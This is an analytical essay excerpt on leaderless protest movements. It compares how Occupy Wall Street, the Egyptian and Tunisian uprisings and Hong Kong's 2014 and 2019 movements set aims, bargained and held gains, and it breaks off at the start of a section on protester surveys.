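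Chenoweth found changes in the campaigns themselves the most convincing explanation for the decline in success rates. Campaigns had become smaller, with average peak participation falling from about 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010. They relied too heavily on street demonstrations and too little on strikes and other forms of non-cooperation. More of them had a violent fringe. Digital organising let them skip the groundwork, as Tufekci also argued, and made it easier for governments to watch them. Chenoweth did not calculate what share of the decline was due to digital or leaderless organising. The causes overlap too much to separate easily, since a movement without a structure may also find it harder to organise a strike or restrain people who throw stones.

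The main rival explanation is that governments have learned to counter protest movements. In an article republished by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Sirianne Dahlum, Sooyeon Kang and colleagues describe how governments spread misinformation online and use digital platforms for surveillance and infiltration. One study they cite found that authoritarian governments organise a counter-demonstration for every seventh protest against them, which lets them present an uprising as a clash between two camps.

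Chenoweth's figures for violent campaigns favour this explanation, because only about 8 per cent have succeeded since 2010, also a low rate by historical standards. A change in how protesters use social media cannot easily explain the failures of guerrilla armies, but better-prepared governments might explain the failures of both groups. Another possibility is that the weakest governments fell in earlier decades, leaving those that are hardest to topple. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to look beyond the overall success rate for each decade and check whether success fell further among loosely organised campaigns than among well-organised ones facing similar governments.

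Dahlum and colleagues, who compare forms of organisation directly, write that leaderless movements appear to be worse at bargaining, manoeuvring around repression and keeping protests nonviolent. Kang's research in progress suggested that when a government makes concessions to a leaderless movement, the movement asks for more. In Lebanon, after the government agreed to major economic changes, protesters went on to demand a new political system.

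Protesters who continue after a government's first concession may be failing to settle, but they may also be showing good judgment. If they have reason to think the government will break its promises, it makes sense to keep up the pressure until the government offers something harder to reverse. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether the protesters could have accepted a trustworthy offer.

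### What fast victories leave behind

Some loosely organised movements bring down governments quickly. The Princeton political scientist Mark Beissinger studied 345 revolutionary episodes since 1900 for *The Revolutionary City* (2022). He found that revolutions had moved from the countryside to the capital, where huge crowds in a central square can paralyse a government within weeks. Such crowds are easiest to assemble around the single negative demand that the ruler must go, and their members agree on little else.

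The speed that helps these revolutions succeed also limits what they change. A crowd that wins in three weeks inherits the old government's police, courts and civil service, whereas a guerrilla army that has fought for fifteen years brings its own officials and soldiers. The crowd's coalition also often breaks up soon after it wins. Beissinger found that the new governments tend to be freer at first, but also weak and prone to losing their gains. His finding shows a conflict between two of the four abilities, because agreeing on the narrowest possible aim makes it easier to win but harder to keep the gains.

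In *From Dissent to Democracy* (2020), Jonathan Pinckney studied 78 transitions that nonviolent resistance had started since the Second World War and identified two conditions that made democracy more likely. People had to stay mobilised after the ruler fell, so that the new leaders still had to answer to them. They also had to give up all-or-nothing street tactics and work through new institutions. In practice, a movement has to persuade people to remain ready to protest without bringing down each new government that disappoints them. This is hard when members have no common way to decide when to stop using all-or-nothing tactics.

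Writing about recent youth uprisings in countries from Nepal to Peru, Chenoweth and Cebul (2026) similarly conclude in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* that decentralised, leaderless organising helps protest spread but complicates bargaining and political transitions. In their view, lasting gains depend on disciplined mobilisation during the transition and on turning protest into electoral and institutional influence. They also cite a study in which 80 per cent of comparable nonviolent campaigns between 1990 and 2020 had substantial youth participation. The protesters' youth is therefore unlikely to explain why so many recent movements have struggled.

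### When repression causes both leaderlessness and failure

Harsh repression can confound all these comparisons because it can both make a movement leaderless and make it fail. Where the police jail anyone who speaks for a movement, people have good reason to avoid having spokespeople. The same police can also clear protesters from public squares and frighten supporters away.

A hypothetical example shows how badly this can distort a comparison. Suppose 50 movements face harsh governments and 50 face mild ones. Under harsh governments, 40 of the movements are leaderless, and every movement has a 20 per cent chance of success, whatever its form. Under mild governments, only 10 are leaderless, and every movement has a 60 per cent chance.

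| | Leaderless movements that succeed | Organised movements that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh governments | 8 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
| Mild governments | 6 of 10 | 24 of 40 |
| All | 14 of 50 (28 per cent) | 26 of 50 (52 per cent) |

An investigator who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that organisation nearly doubles a movement's chances, but in this example organisation has no effect on them.

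The obvious remedy, comparing movements that face equally harsh governments, is difficult because repression is partly a response to the movement. A government may repress a well-organised opposition most harshly because it fears it most, which would make organisation look less useful than it is. Or a leaderless movement may fail to restrain its violent fringe and so give the police an excuse for a crackdown. The crackdown is then one of the ways leaderlessness does harm, and an investigator who adjusts for it will remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

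Comparisons also depend on when researchers classify a movement. If the police arrest a movement's whole committee in the first week, a researcher who describes its structure in the third may record an organised movement as leaderless and count its defeat against leaderless movements. To avoid this, researchers would have to record both the movement's structure and the government's usual treatment of opponents before the confrontation begins. Repression might also do more damage to one form than to the other, as Dahlum and colleagues suggest, but researchers could detect this only with data on both forms under both harsher and milder governments. Organised movements under very harsh governments are the hardest to find, because many of them hide their organisation.

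## Case histories from 2011: Occupy Wall Street, Egypt and Tunisia

In early 2011, uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt drove out two presidents who had each ruled for more than twenty years. That September, protesters who had watched both uprisings began camping near Wall Street. None of the three movements began with a central command. They faced very different governments, so their results alone cannot show what difference leaderlessness made. Comparing how each movement responded to offers and deadlines is more useful.

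### How a proposal passed in Zuccotti Park

On 17 September 2011 about 2,000 people gathered in lower Manhattan and occupied Zuccotti Park, a privately owned square open to the public. Milkman, Luce and Lewis (2013) interviewed 25 core activists for *Changing the Subject* and concluded that experienced organisers had planned the occupation at open meetings in July and August. These meetings, called General Assemblies, continued in the park and were at first the movement's only official decision-making body, while working groups handled tasks such as food, security and publicity.

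The organisers wanted the assembly to decide by consensus. According to Common Dreams' *Enacting the Impossible (On Consensus Decision Making)* (2011), an organiser's account, even the assemblies in Greece and Spain had not attempted this. A proposal went through roughly these steps:

1. A working group drafted the proposal, asked for advice and submitted it to the facilitators, the volunteers who ran the meetings. The Occupy Wall Street General Assembly's *Handout for making a proposal to the General Assembly* also required a review period, with exceptions for emergencies that nobody could have foreseen.
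2. The group presented the proposal. The park had a ban on amplification, so the people nearest the speaker repeated each phrase for those behind them.
3. People asked questions, and then a new list of speakers raised concerns. Facilitators gave priority to women, people of colour and others who tended to speak less.
4. Anyone with a serious moral or practical objection could "block" the proposal by crossing their arms. They usually explained why and suggested an amendment that would satisfy them.
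5. If a block remained, the assembly voted, and the proposal needed 90 per cent support. This was called modified consensus.

*The General Assembly* (Writers for the 99%, 2011) described a block as an extreme measure, signalling that the objector would leave if the group ignored the concern. The 90 per cent figure comes from *occupy wall street comes the boston* (2011), a blog post about the Boston camp, which copied the rule. Truthout's *Protesters Debate What Demands, if Any, to Make* gives two-thirds instead, but a reporter who watched a later vote also recorded 90 per cent.

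In *A night in the park*, the labour historian Jeremy Brecher (2011) described seeing the procedure work one October night on a request for $25,000 for computers and video equipment. People asked whether it could be done more cheaply and what would happen if someone stole the equipment. One man threatened to block the proposal unless the finance group had approved it, and immediately learned that it had. The proposal passed without a vote. Repeating every phrase made the meeting take two or three times as long, but Brecher thought almost everyone ended up willing to help carry out the decision.

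Occupy's 90 per cent rule let small minorities block proposals, because a proposal needed at least nine supporters for every opponent. In a meeting of 200 people, 21 opponents were enough. The truce in the valley, with 31 villages in favour and 9 against, would pass under a two-thirds rule but fail under Occupy's.

The rule also made it hard to change decisions when circumstances changed. On 10 November the movement set aside $30,000 to send observers to Egypt's parliamentary elections, and five days later the police cleared the park. *Occupy Wall Street Mission to Egypt Debated* (Lee, 2011) is an eyewitness account of the assembly considering an amendment to the plan a week after the eviction. The amendment's sponsor argued that the eviction had strained the movement's people and money. The amendment failed because five people blocked it, not all of them backed down, and more than 10 per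 cent voted against it. A plan that needed 90 per cent support to pass could therefore stay in place with little more than 10 per cent. This was a small case of tactical freeze caused by a voting rule rather than the lack of one.

The assembly could still move quickly when nearly everyone agreed. On the morning of 13 October, the park's owner announced that it would clean the park the next day and that people could no longer lie down there. Many occupiers took this as an eviction. An emergency assembly met soon after noon and voted $3,000 for mops and power washers so the occupiers could clean the park themselves. The direct action group proposed linking arms around the park, and the movement asked supporters across the city to arrive by six the next morning. The owner and the mayor then abandoned the plan. Brecher credited the assembly's strategy, while the mayor said that other politicians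 had pressured the owner. Both explanations could be true, since a large crowd gives politicians a reason to intervene.

During the same meeting, the legal group asked to hold "conversations – not negotiations" with the police about the next day and promised to make no offers without the assembly's approval. Delegates with these instructions could carry messages but not reach an agreement during the talks.

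The movement also had trouble keeping its own members to an agreement. Neighbours wanted less drumming in the park, and the local community board made this a condition of its support. Three weeks of talks with the drummers, sometimes with professional mediators, had achieved little. When someone at the assembly asked how it would enforce a limit, the answer was that it could only talk to the drummers. They began to negotiate only under the threat of eviction. *Networked Politics from Tahrir to Taksim* (Tufekci, 2013) says the dispute almost closed the camp. The drummers were in the same position as the nine villages that rejected the truce.

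In early November, the journalist Eidelson reported, the movement held the first meeting of a spokes council, made up of representatives from the working groups, which was supposed to coordinate money and legal matters. The council addressed a weakness of the assemblies. Writers for the 99% noted that most people at one assembly would not be at the next, and some were hostile to the movement. A council of working groups comes closer to the fixed list of members that Lamport's generals needed. But it started less than two weeks before the eviction, too late to show whether it would work.

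### Why no demand got through

Some participants wanted specific demands from the start. A planning meeting in August rejected a proposal to draw them up. In October a Demands Working Group tried again, and one meeting drew about 25 people. It settled on a government jobs programme modelled on the New Deal of the 1930s. Mother Jones' *Occupy Protesters’ One Demand* (2011) reported that the money would come largely from ending America's wars and taxing the rich.

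The group took its proposal, a demand for 25 million new jobs, to the assembly on 30 October. About 200 people attended, according to HuffPost's *The Revolution Will Not Have Demands (Yet)* (2011). One man shouted that any demand would validate the American government. Others questioned whether the working group had followed its own procedures and whether it had the right to bring a proposal. After an hour and 16 "clarifying questions", most of which were really speeches, the facilitators and the group agreed to postpone the proposal for a week. No formal demand ever passed. The National Memo's *Occupy Wall Street Tables Resolution Denouncing Two-Party System* reported that on another evening the assembly also put off a resolution refusing support to both main parties.

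The New York City General Assembly did adopt a declaration listing its grievances against corporations. It ended the declaration by urging people everywhere to occupy public space and create their own process for solving problems, and added a note that the list was incomplete. People could agree to a list like this without ranking the grievances.

Occupy Wall Street's lack of demands doesn't prove that most participants opposed them. Just over a tenth of the people at any meeting could block a proposal, and postponing a decision suited opponents equally well. Occupy protesters in Austin, Texas, agreed on four demands, including tax reform, so a camp of this kind could reach agreement.

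### What outlasted the eviction

The police cleared Zuccotti Park on 15 November 2011, during a wave of evictions across the country. The occupation had no leader whose arrest would end it, but the park had served as its hub. After losing it, the movement broke into smaller groups, as another movement might have done after its leader's arrest. Assemblies continued in the park and at a public atrium nearby, but Writers for the 99% reported that the police refused to let anyone with a large bag into the park. This excluded many of the people who had slept there. A week after the eviction, Lee found the assembly stuck debating whether to spend $350 on a court fee to stop the city from discarding the occupiers' confiscated belongings.

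The clearest effect of the occupation was on public debate. Common Dreams (2012) counted how often four leading newspapers used the phrase "income inequality" and found between 8 and 15 uses a month from June to September 2011. The count rose to 44 in October and 52 in November, and peaked at 64 in January, when 13 of the articles were about President Obama's State of the Union address. By March it had fallen to 16, just above the June to September range.

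A count of one phrase over ten months may miss a slower change. In *The Rise of Inequality*, Gaby and Caren (2016) analysed 7,024 articles about inequality that eight newspapers published before, during and after the occupation. They found that Occupy increased attention to inequality and shifted coverage towards the middle class and the minimum wage. They also argued that a radical movement can set off such coverage but cannot control it once other people join in. A member of the Demands Working Group had warned of this in October, saying that if the movement made no demands, the political parties would make them on its behalf.

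Activists went on to use Occupy's networks for other projects. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in October 2012, Occupy Sandy organised tens of thousands of relief workers. Another offshoot, Strike Debt, raised about $700,000, bought overdue debts from collectors at a fraction of their face value and cancelled roughly $32 million of them. Its successor, the Debt Collective, organised former students of Corinthian Colleges, a failed for-profit chain, to refuse to repay their federal loans. They demanded that the government cancel the loans, and in 2022 it cancelled $5.8 billion for about 560,000 borrowers. Lawsuits and state investigations had added to the pressure, so the strike was only partly responsible.

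The sociologist Calhoun (2013) saw no shame in Occupy being "more moment than movement", since a short burst of joint action can influence many later campaigns. Milkman and her colleagues re-interviewed more than 20 participants for The Nation (2021), and none regretted taking part. Many now thought that leaderlessness and the refusal to focus on demands had been necessary for Occupy's success but not sufficient. Several had designed rules for their later groups to deal with members who behaved badly, and many had turned to elections. Inequality had continued to widen.

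### The case for refusing demands

The fullest defence of Occupy's choice is CrimethInc.'s *Why We Don’t Make Demands* (2015), by an anarchist collective. It treats the absence of demands as a strategy, and suggests that movements set "objectives" which they pursue themselves. Its main arguments run as follows:

- Stating the least you would accept weakens your bargaining position, so it is better to keep up the pressure and wait for an offer.
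- A movement without a fixed programme can attract people with different aims, and does not collapse when events overtake a demand.
- Asking the authorities for change strengthens the belief that only they can make it, and they could not grant the deepest changes anyway.
- Demands require negotiators, who then have a reason to control or disown the members who will not accept their bargains.

The second argument has the best support. Milkman and colleagues concluded that Occupy drew in people who had never worked together largely because it made no formal demands and united around the slogan "We are the 99%". But 97 per cent of the 729 people they surveyed at a rally in May 2012 called themselves supporters, so the survey cannot show how many others stayed away because they didn't know what Occupy wanted. One of the protesters who proposed demands expected them to attract more union members.

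The bargaining argument is mistaken because an opening demand need not reveal the minimum a movement would accept. A union can ask for 10 per cent without revealing that it would accept 4. More importantly, a movement that waits for an offer must be able to recognise an acceptable one and agree to it, which would have required 90 per cent support in Occupy's assembly.

CrimethInc. also uses Brazil to show that winning a demand can be worthless. In 2013 huge protests forced the authorities to cancel a twenty-cent rise in transport fares. Larger rises followed about eighteen months later, when the protests had ended. The case shows a movement failing to hold a gain, but it is odd evidence against making demands, because the protesters had won something concrete. A movement that pursues an objective by itself, without making demands, can lose it in the same way.

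Occupy's results suggest that the argument applies only to some goals. People could talk about inequality, deliver food after a storm and buy up bad debts without anyone's consent, so having no demands did little harm to these efforts. But only a legislature could tax the rich or create 25 million jobs. When a goal depends on an opponent's decision, somebody has to tell the opponent what decision would be enough, as the Debt Collective did.

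### Egypt: nobody who could send the crowd home

Wael Ghonim, a marketing manager at Google, secretly ran a Facebook page called "We Are All Khaled Said", named after a young man whom Egyptian police had beaten to death in 2010. He used the page to help call the protests that began on 25 January 2011. Security officers seized Ghonim a few days later and held him until 7 February. By then, hundreds of thousands of people had filled Tahrir Square in Cairo.

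Tufekci recounts a passage from Ghonim's memoir, *Revolution 2.0*, in which top officials of President Hosni Mubarak tried to negotiate with him to end the demonstrations. Ghonim could only chuckle, because he had no power to end them. The officials' mistake was understandable, since he had helped bring people into the streets, but that gave him no authority to send them home. Many had come for other reasons, and Tufekci's non-random survey of people in Tahrir found a great many who had never protested before.

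The government also tried negotiating with people who held more formal positions. On 6 February Vice-President Omar Suleiman met opposition parties, the Muslim Brotherhood and a few young activists, and published a list of promised reforms. The protesters stayed in the square. Nobody at the meeting could commit them to a deal, but they also had good reason to distrust the offer. On 1 February Mubarak had promised not to stand for another term, and the next day men on horses and camels had charged the protesters. An elected delegation with full powers might also have turned Suleiman down.

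The lack of a negotiator probably helped the Egyptian protesters get what they wanted most, Mubarak's resignation. As Tufekci and the Kenyan organisers both argue, nobody can bargain away a leaderless movement in private. CrimethInc. suggests that Mubarak might have stayed in power if he had offered more, sooner. A committee of opposition politicians might have accepted a promise of elections in September, but the crowd held out until he resigned on 11 February.

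### Protest during the internet shutdown

Soon after midnight on 28 January, the government cut off almost all of Egypt's internet access, and mobile phones stopped working. Phone calls returned the next day and the internet on 2 February. The protests on 28 January were still the biggest up to that point, and the police lost control of Cairo by the evening, which suggests that the movement did not depend on its digital links.

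The political scientist Navid Hassanpour examined where protests took place in Cairo before, during and after the shutdown. He found that they spread to many more parts of the city when communications failed. He suggested three reasons. The shutdown showed people who had taken no interest in politics that something serious was happening. It sent people outside to find out what was going on. It also made one large gathering harder to arrange, so many local ones formed, which were harder for the police to contain.

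He supported this with a threshold model, in which people join a protest once a large enough share of the people they can observe have joined. Suppose that 10 people in a neighbourhood of 100 are determined to protest, and everyone else will join only if at least 40 per cent of the others they can observe do so. If all 100 can observe one another, the other 90 see a turnout of about 10 per cent and stay at home. Suppose a shutdown then leaves people able to observe only the nine other residents of their street. If five of the determined protesters live in one street, the other five residents see five of their nine neighbours protesting and join, which raises the turnout from 10 to 15. If each of the ten streets has one determined protester, however, the turnout stays at 10.

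In the model, better communication can sometimes discourage protest because it also lets cautious people see how many others are staying at home. This does not contradict Chwe's example, because his protesters were all willing to act, whereas most people in this model are unwilling and full information confirms that they are.

The evidence from Cairo is less clear than the model. Activists had already called a "Friday of Anger" for 28 January, and the Muslim Brotherhood had decided to take part. Noon prayers gathered people at mosques across the city, which would have spread out the protests even with working phones. The government also chose that day for the shutdown because it expected trouble. Hassanpour's comparison shows that the protests did not need the internet that day and that they spread across the city, but it cannot fully separate the effect of the shutdown from the effects of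 the planned protest and Friday prayers.

The mosques gave people known places to gather without phones, which was enough to start a march with one obvious aim. Nobody had to choose between rival proposals or approve a settlement while the phones were down, so the episode doesn't show whether a movement can do either during a shutdown.

### Who gained from Mubarak's fall

Mubarak handed power to the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces, a committee of generals. The protesters' central demand had been that he leave office. This was the kind of single negative demand that Beissinger described, or in Tufekci's phrase a "no" rather than a "go". The generals could meet it without giving up the army's businesses, its courts or its control of the transition.

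In March 2011 Egypt's generals held a referendum on a short set of constitutional amendments that opened the way to early elections. Many of the young activists campaigned against it, fearing that early elections would favour groups that were already organised. The Muslim Brotherhood, which was founded in 1928 and had members, charities and local branches across the country, campaigned for it. About 77 per cent of voters approved the amendments.

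As the activists had feared, the Brotherhood's party and its allies won nearly half of the elected seats in the parliamentary elections that followed, and an ultraconservative Islamist alliance won about a quarter. The Revolution Continues, an alliance that included many of the young people from Tahrir, won fewer than ten of the 498 seats. The Brotherhood had joined the uprising late, but it could choose candidates, print leaflets and get its supporters to the polls.

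CrimethInc. argues instead that the revolution failed because it left the army and the security services in place while the crowds were still in the streets. This is plausible, but dismantling an army is a far more complicated aim than removing a president. Protesters would have had to agree on what to demand next, and how long to stay in the streets for it, when most of them believed they had won.

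### The presidential election of 2012

The first round of Egypt's presidential election in May 2012 shows what a movement could lose by being unable to agree. Only the top two candidates would advance to a run-off. The official results for the top five were as follows.

| Candidate | Background | Votes | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamed Morsi | Muslim Brotherhood | 5,764,952 | 24.8 |
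| Ahmed Shafik | Mubarak's last prime minister | 5,505,327 | 23.7 |
| Hamdeen Sabahi | Left-wing nationalist | 4,820,273 | 20.7 |
| Abdel Moneim Aboul Fotouh | Former Brotherhood leader, now independent | 4,065,239 | 17.5 |
| Amr Moussa | Former foreign minister | 2,588,850 | 11.1 |

Sabahi and Aboul Fotouh had both courted voters who wanted neither the old government nor the Brotherhood. Neither candidate reached the run-off, although their combined 8,885,512 votes, or 38.2 per cent, far exceeded the total of either finalist.

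If Aboul Fotouh and Sabahi both stood, both risked losing. If one withdrew, the other would probably reach the runoff, and most of their shared supporters would prefer that to a choice between Morsi and Shafik. But each wanted the other to withdraw, and talks about a joint ticket failed. Early polls were also a poor guide to which of them should stand aside. Aboul Fotouh had looked like one of the favourites for much of the campaign, but Sabahi rose late and finished ahead of him. If the weaker candidate in the early polls had withdrawn, it would have been Sabahi, who went on to win more votes.

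A joint candidate would not have won all of Aboul Fotouh's and Sabahi's votes. Aboul Fotouh had the support of liberals and of the main ultraconservative Islamist party, whose voters might have preferred Morsi to a secular leftist like Sabahi. Some of Sabahi's supporters distrusted anyone who had been in the Brotherhood and might have chosen Shafik.

A joint candidate could have lost about 2.17 million votes, or 24 per cent of the combined vote, to the two finalists and still reached the runoff. This assumes the worst case, in which the defecting votes, r, leave the finalists level with each other. Each finalist then has (11,270,279 + r) ÷ 2 votes, where 11,270,279 is their actual combined total. The joint candidate has 8,885,512 − r, which is more than either finalist has as long as r is below about 2.17 million. In this worst case, Sabahi as the joint candidate would have needed to keep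 about 47 per cent of Aboul Fotouh's voters, and Aboul Fotouh about 55 per cent of Sabahi's. If the disappointed voters had all stayed at home instead, 17 per cent and 30 per cent would have been enough.

A joint candidate would therefore very likely have reached the run-off, unless the alliance had driven many supporters of other candidates, such as Moussa, to Shafik. The result of the run-off would have been harder to predict, and the presidency carried limited power. Days before the run-off, the constitutional court ruled against the elected parliament, and the generals dissolved it and took over its power to make laws.

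Morsi won the run-off with 51.7 per cent. In November 2012 he issued a decree that put his decisions beyond the reach of the courts, and by the following June enormous crowds were demanding that he leave. Again the protesters agreed on who should go, and the army decided what came next. On 3 July 2013 General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi removed Morsi. In August the security forces killed at least 817 people at a single sit-in by Morsi's supporters, according to Human Rights Watch, and in November a new law gave the police wide powers to ban protests. Sisi won the presidency in 2014 with about 97 per cent of the vote, against Sabahi as his only opponent.

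### Tunisia: how the Quartet brokered a settlement

Tunisia's uprising also started without a national leadership. After a street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire in December 2010, protests spread from town to town. But unlike Egypt, Tunisia had a trade union federation, the Tunisian General Labour Union (UGTT), with hundreds of thousands of members and branches in every region. Its national leaders had been close to the government of President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, but many local branches sheltered protesters and called regional strikes, and the national leaders eventually followed. Ben Ali fled on 14 January 2011.

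Tunisia's 2011 settlement nearly collapsed in 2013. Ennahda, an Islamist party, led the government, having won the most seats in the assembly that was to write a constitution. Gunmen murdered the left-wing politician Chokri Belaid in February and another opposition politician, Mohamed Brahmi, in July. Dozens of deputies walked out, crowds camped outside the assembly to demand its dissolution, and the speaker suspended its work.

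The UGTT joined with the employers' federation, the Tunisian Human Rights League and the lawyers' association to form the National Dialogue Quartet. Each side feared making the first concession. Ennahda did not want to give up the government before the constitution was finished, in case its opponents then abandoned the process. The opposition did not want to return to the assembly while Ennahda could stay in power indefinitely. The Quartet proposed a road map that linked these steps and set a timetable for them. The parties would choose an independent prime minister, the government would resign, and the assembly would finish the constitution and set up an electoral commission.

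Parties had to sign the road map to take part in the dialogue, and 21 did so at a public ceremony on 5 October 2013. The signing made the terms common knowledge among the party leaders. The steps ran months late but happened largely in the planned order. In December the parties chose Mehdi Jomaa, the industry minister, as prime minister. In January 2014 the assembly elected the electoral commission, and the Ennahda prime minister resigned the next day. On 26 January the assembly approved the constitution with 200 of its 216 votes. Elections followed that autumn, and the Quartet received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2015.

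The UGTT could do this partly because it could punish refusal. It had called general strikes after both murders, and people knew its members would obey. It was not running for office, so the parties did not have to fear that it wanted to govern, although Ennahda saw it as closer to the opposition. The employers' presence helped offset that suspicion. The parties could also keep their side of the bargain. Ennahda's leader, Rached Ghannouchi, persuaded his reluctant party to leave office. Nobody in Tahrir Square could have persuaded the crowd to accept a similar concession.

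Other conditions favoured a deal. The Egyptian army had overthrown Morsi only weeks before Brahmi's murder, and Ennahda could see what might happen to an Islamist party that refused to compromise. Tunisia's army was small and had little history of governing, so the opposition could not count on it to take power on their behalf. The UGTT might have achieved much less if it had faced Egypt's generals.

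The bargain settled who would govern and under what rules, but it did not address the unemployment and regional poverty that had started the uprising, and both continued. The young people who had protested in 2010 and 2011 had little part in the negotiations.

### Tunisia after 2021

Kais Saied, a law lecturer with no party, won the presidency by a landslide in 2019. On 25 July 2021, amid a severe wave of Covid-19 and public anger at a quarrelling parliament, he dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament, citing emergency powers in the 2014 constitution. Many Tunisians celebrated in the streets. The constitution also provided for a court that could have ruled on whether he was allowed to do this, but in seven years the parties had never agreed on its members.

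Saied then ruled by decree, dissolved parliament in March 2022 and replaced the constitution that July in a referendum with turnout of only about 30 per cent. The police arrested leading opponents in 2023, including Ghannouchi. Saied won a second term in October 2024 with about 90 per cent of the vote, after the authorities had jailed or excluded most of his serious rivals. In 2025 a court gave dozens of politicians, lawyers and others long prison sentences for conspiracy.

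The UGTT still had its members and its power to strike, but it did not use them against Saied at first. It shared some of the public's anger at the parties and asked for guarantees rather than a reversal. By the time it opposed him more firmly, it was weaker and divided. It called a general strike for 21 January 2026, but its secretary-general, Noureddine Taboubi, submitted his resignation in December 2025. Saied was still in power at the start of 2026, and his term runs until 2029. An organisation that can enforce a bargain will do so only if it wants to, and its members may disagree about whether a particular breach is worth a fight.

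### The three cases on the four abilities

| Ability | Occupy Wall Street | Egypt | Tunisia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting aims | Weak: agreed on grievances but never ranked them | Strong until Mubarak fell, weak afterwards | Strong in 2013: the road map set out aims and their order |
| Adapting | Mixed: met the cleaning deadline, but could not revise the Egypt trip; offshoots found new methods | Mixed: protests spread during the shutdown, but activists did not build an electoral force in time | Strong in 2013: the UGTT moved from strikes to mediation; weak after 2021 |
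| Making binding agreements | Weak: no power to negotiate or to restrain the drummers | Weak: nobody could commit the square, and the two candidates failed to unite | Strong: 21 parties signed, and the government resigned |
| Holding gains | Mixed: more attention to inequality and lasting networks, but few changes in policy | Failed: military-backed rule returned in 2013 | Held from 2014 to 2021, then lost |

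These scores describe different kinds of group. Occupy's are mostly for an assembly, Egypt's are for a crowd and the activists who emerged from it, and Tunisia's are for organisations that predated the uprising and negotiated after it ended. Tunisia therefore suggests that a settlement can follow a leaderless uprising if organisations with their own members and procedures survive it and are willing to step in, but it is poor evidence that a leaderless crowd can make a settlement itself.

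## Case history: Hong Kong in 2014 and 2019

Hong Kong had two mass movements within five years, against the same authorities and partly for the same aims. The 2014 movement had recognised leaders, while the 2019 movement deliberately avoided having any. Lee, Yuen and colleagues (2019), in *Hong Kong’s Summer of Uprising*, found that about 61 per cent of the protesters they surveyed in 2019 had also joined the 2014 movement. Although the two Hong Kong movements began with different demands, this overlap makes them easier to compare than the movements in Egypt and Tunisia.

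Hong Kong is a former British colony that has belonged to China since 1997 but kept its own courts, police and civil liberties. Its residents could protest but could not choose their government. A committee of mostly Beijing supporters picked the chief executive, and voters directly elected only part of the legislature.

### The student leaders of 2014

In August 2014 Beijing ruled that residents could vote for the chief executive in 2017, but only for candidates approved by a nominating committee. Benny Tai, a legal scholar, had spent 20 months preparing to occupy roads in the financial district in support of free elections. Student protests brought the occupation forward to 28 September. The police fired tear gas that day, and much larger crowds came out. Protesters held main roads in several districts for 79 days. People called this the Umbrella Movement, after the umbrellas protesters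 used against pepper spray.

The Hong Kong Federation of Students became the movement's recognised leader without planning to. On 21 October five of its representatives met five officials for about two hours on live television. Carrie Lam, then the government's second-ranking official, led the other side. The students wanted Beijing to withdraw its ruling. The officials offered only to send Beijing a report on public opinion and to consider a forum on reform after 2017, an offer the students found too vague.

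The organisers then announced a vote in the occupied areas on how to respond. They called it off hours before it was due to start and apologised for not consulting the protesters enough. Recognised leaders had got the movement a meeting, but it still had no accepted way to decide how to answer an offer. In November three of the students tried to fly to Beijing to put their case, but the airline told them the authorities had cancelled their travel permits.

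Lee and colleagues give several reasons for the movement's failure. Beijing set the rules on elections, and the protesters had no allies in national politics. More residents opposed the occupation than supported it. After the first week the government mostly held back and let the disruption turn people against the protesters. Some protesters wanted to use force while the leaders insisted on nonviolence, and this disagreement grew into a split between the main site and a rougher one across the harbour. The police cleared the last sites in December.

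Joshua Wong and two other student leaders of the 2014 occupation went to prison in 2017, though the city's top court eventually overturned their sentences. In April 2019 a court convicted nine leading figures, four of whom received prison terms of 8 to 16 months. An opinion piece, Quillette's *How the Hong Kong Protestors' Tactical Brilliance Backed Beijing into a Corner* (2019), argued that the authorities had made an example of these leaders and that the next movement had sensibly avoided having leaders who could be jailed. But the 2014 leaders were free throughout the occupation, so their imprisonment cannot explain why it failed.

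Protesters had another reason to avoid leaders. According to Lee and colleagues, if no group could speak for everyone, people with different ideologies and methods did not have to agree on one line, which reduced the quarrelling that had worn down the 2014 movement.

### How people coordinated in 2019

In February 2019 the government proposed a law that would let it extradite suspects to mainland China. Organisers counted a million people at a march against it on 9 June. Three days later protesters surrounded the legislature and forced it to cancel its meeting. Lam, now chief executive, suspended the bill on 15 June, and the organisers counted two million marchers the next day. The police gave much lower figures for both marches.

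The movement included organisations, such as the Civil Human Rights Front, a coalition that organised the largest marches. Lai, in *A 'Leader-full' Movement Under Authoritarianism*, prefers to call it full of leaders rather than leaderless. But nobody could command the participants, who described this as having "no main stage".

The 2019 protesters met mainly on LIHKG, an online forum similar to Reddit. Lee, Liang and colleagues (2021) explained why its design suited them in *Affordances, movement dynamics, and a centralized digital communication platform*. Facebook gives each user a different selection of posts, but LIHKG showed everyone the same lists of the most popular posts of the moment, the day and the week. Readers chose which posts reached the lists by reacting to them, so the forum worked like a continuous vote. It also came close to creating common knowledge, because anyone who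 saw a call for a strike at the top of the list could assume that thousands of others had also seen it.

LIHKG users could not follow one another or build a visible reputation score, which made it hard for anyone to become a lasting leader. The researchers listed the 20 most influential users for each month from June to December. One person made the list in four months, two others did in two months each, and everyone else appeared only once.

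The LIHKG forum worked well for proposing a march, which needs only the people who like the idea. It was much less suited to accepting a settlement, because it had no register of voters and no closing time, and people who disliked a popular proposal did not have to go along with it. In a survey of 418 protesters on 26 June, 80 per cent had read LIHKG for information, but only 25 per cent had voted there on movement issues.

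Protesters did more of the detailed planning on Telegram, a messaging app. Its largest groups had tens of thousands of members, and some held polls during protests. On the evening of 21 June, about 4,000 people voted on whether to stay outside police headquarters. Fewer than half chose to leave, and the siege went on for hours. Large groups were also hubs that the police could attack, and in June the police arrested the administrator of one. Quillette reported that when a cyberattack slowed Telegram, protesters passed messages directly between nearby phones.

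Crowdfunding paid for things that volunteers could not supply. In June 2019 an online appeal raised more than HK$5 million (about US$640,000) in under a day for advertisements in foreign newspapers. Bail and legal fees needed steadier funding, which came partly from the 612 Humanitarian Relief Fund. Donors could remain anonymous, but the fund had named trustees who were responsible for its bank account, and the police arrested several of them in 2022.

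In 2019, protesters followed the martial arts star Bruce Lee's advice to "be water". They gathered quickly, moved when the police arrived and reappeared elsewhere, whereas the 2014 movement had defended fixed sites. They also adopted a norm against publicly condemning or informing on fellow protesters, which they expressed as "don't snitch, don't split up". In another slogan, they compared themselves to people climbing a mountain together, each in their own way.

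### What protesters told researchers

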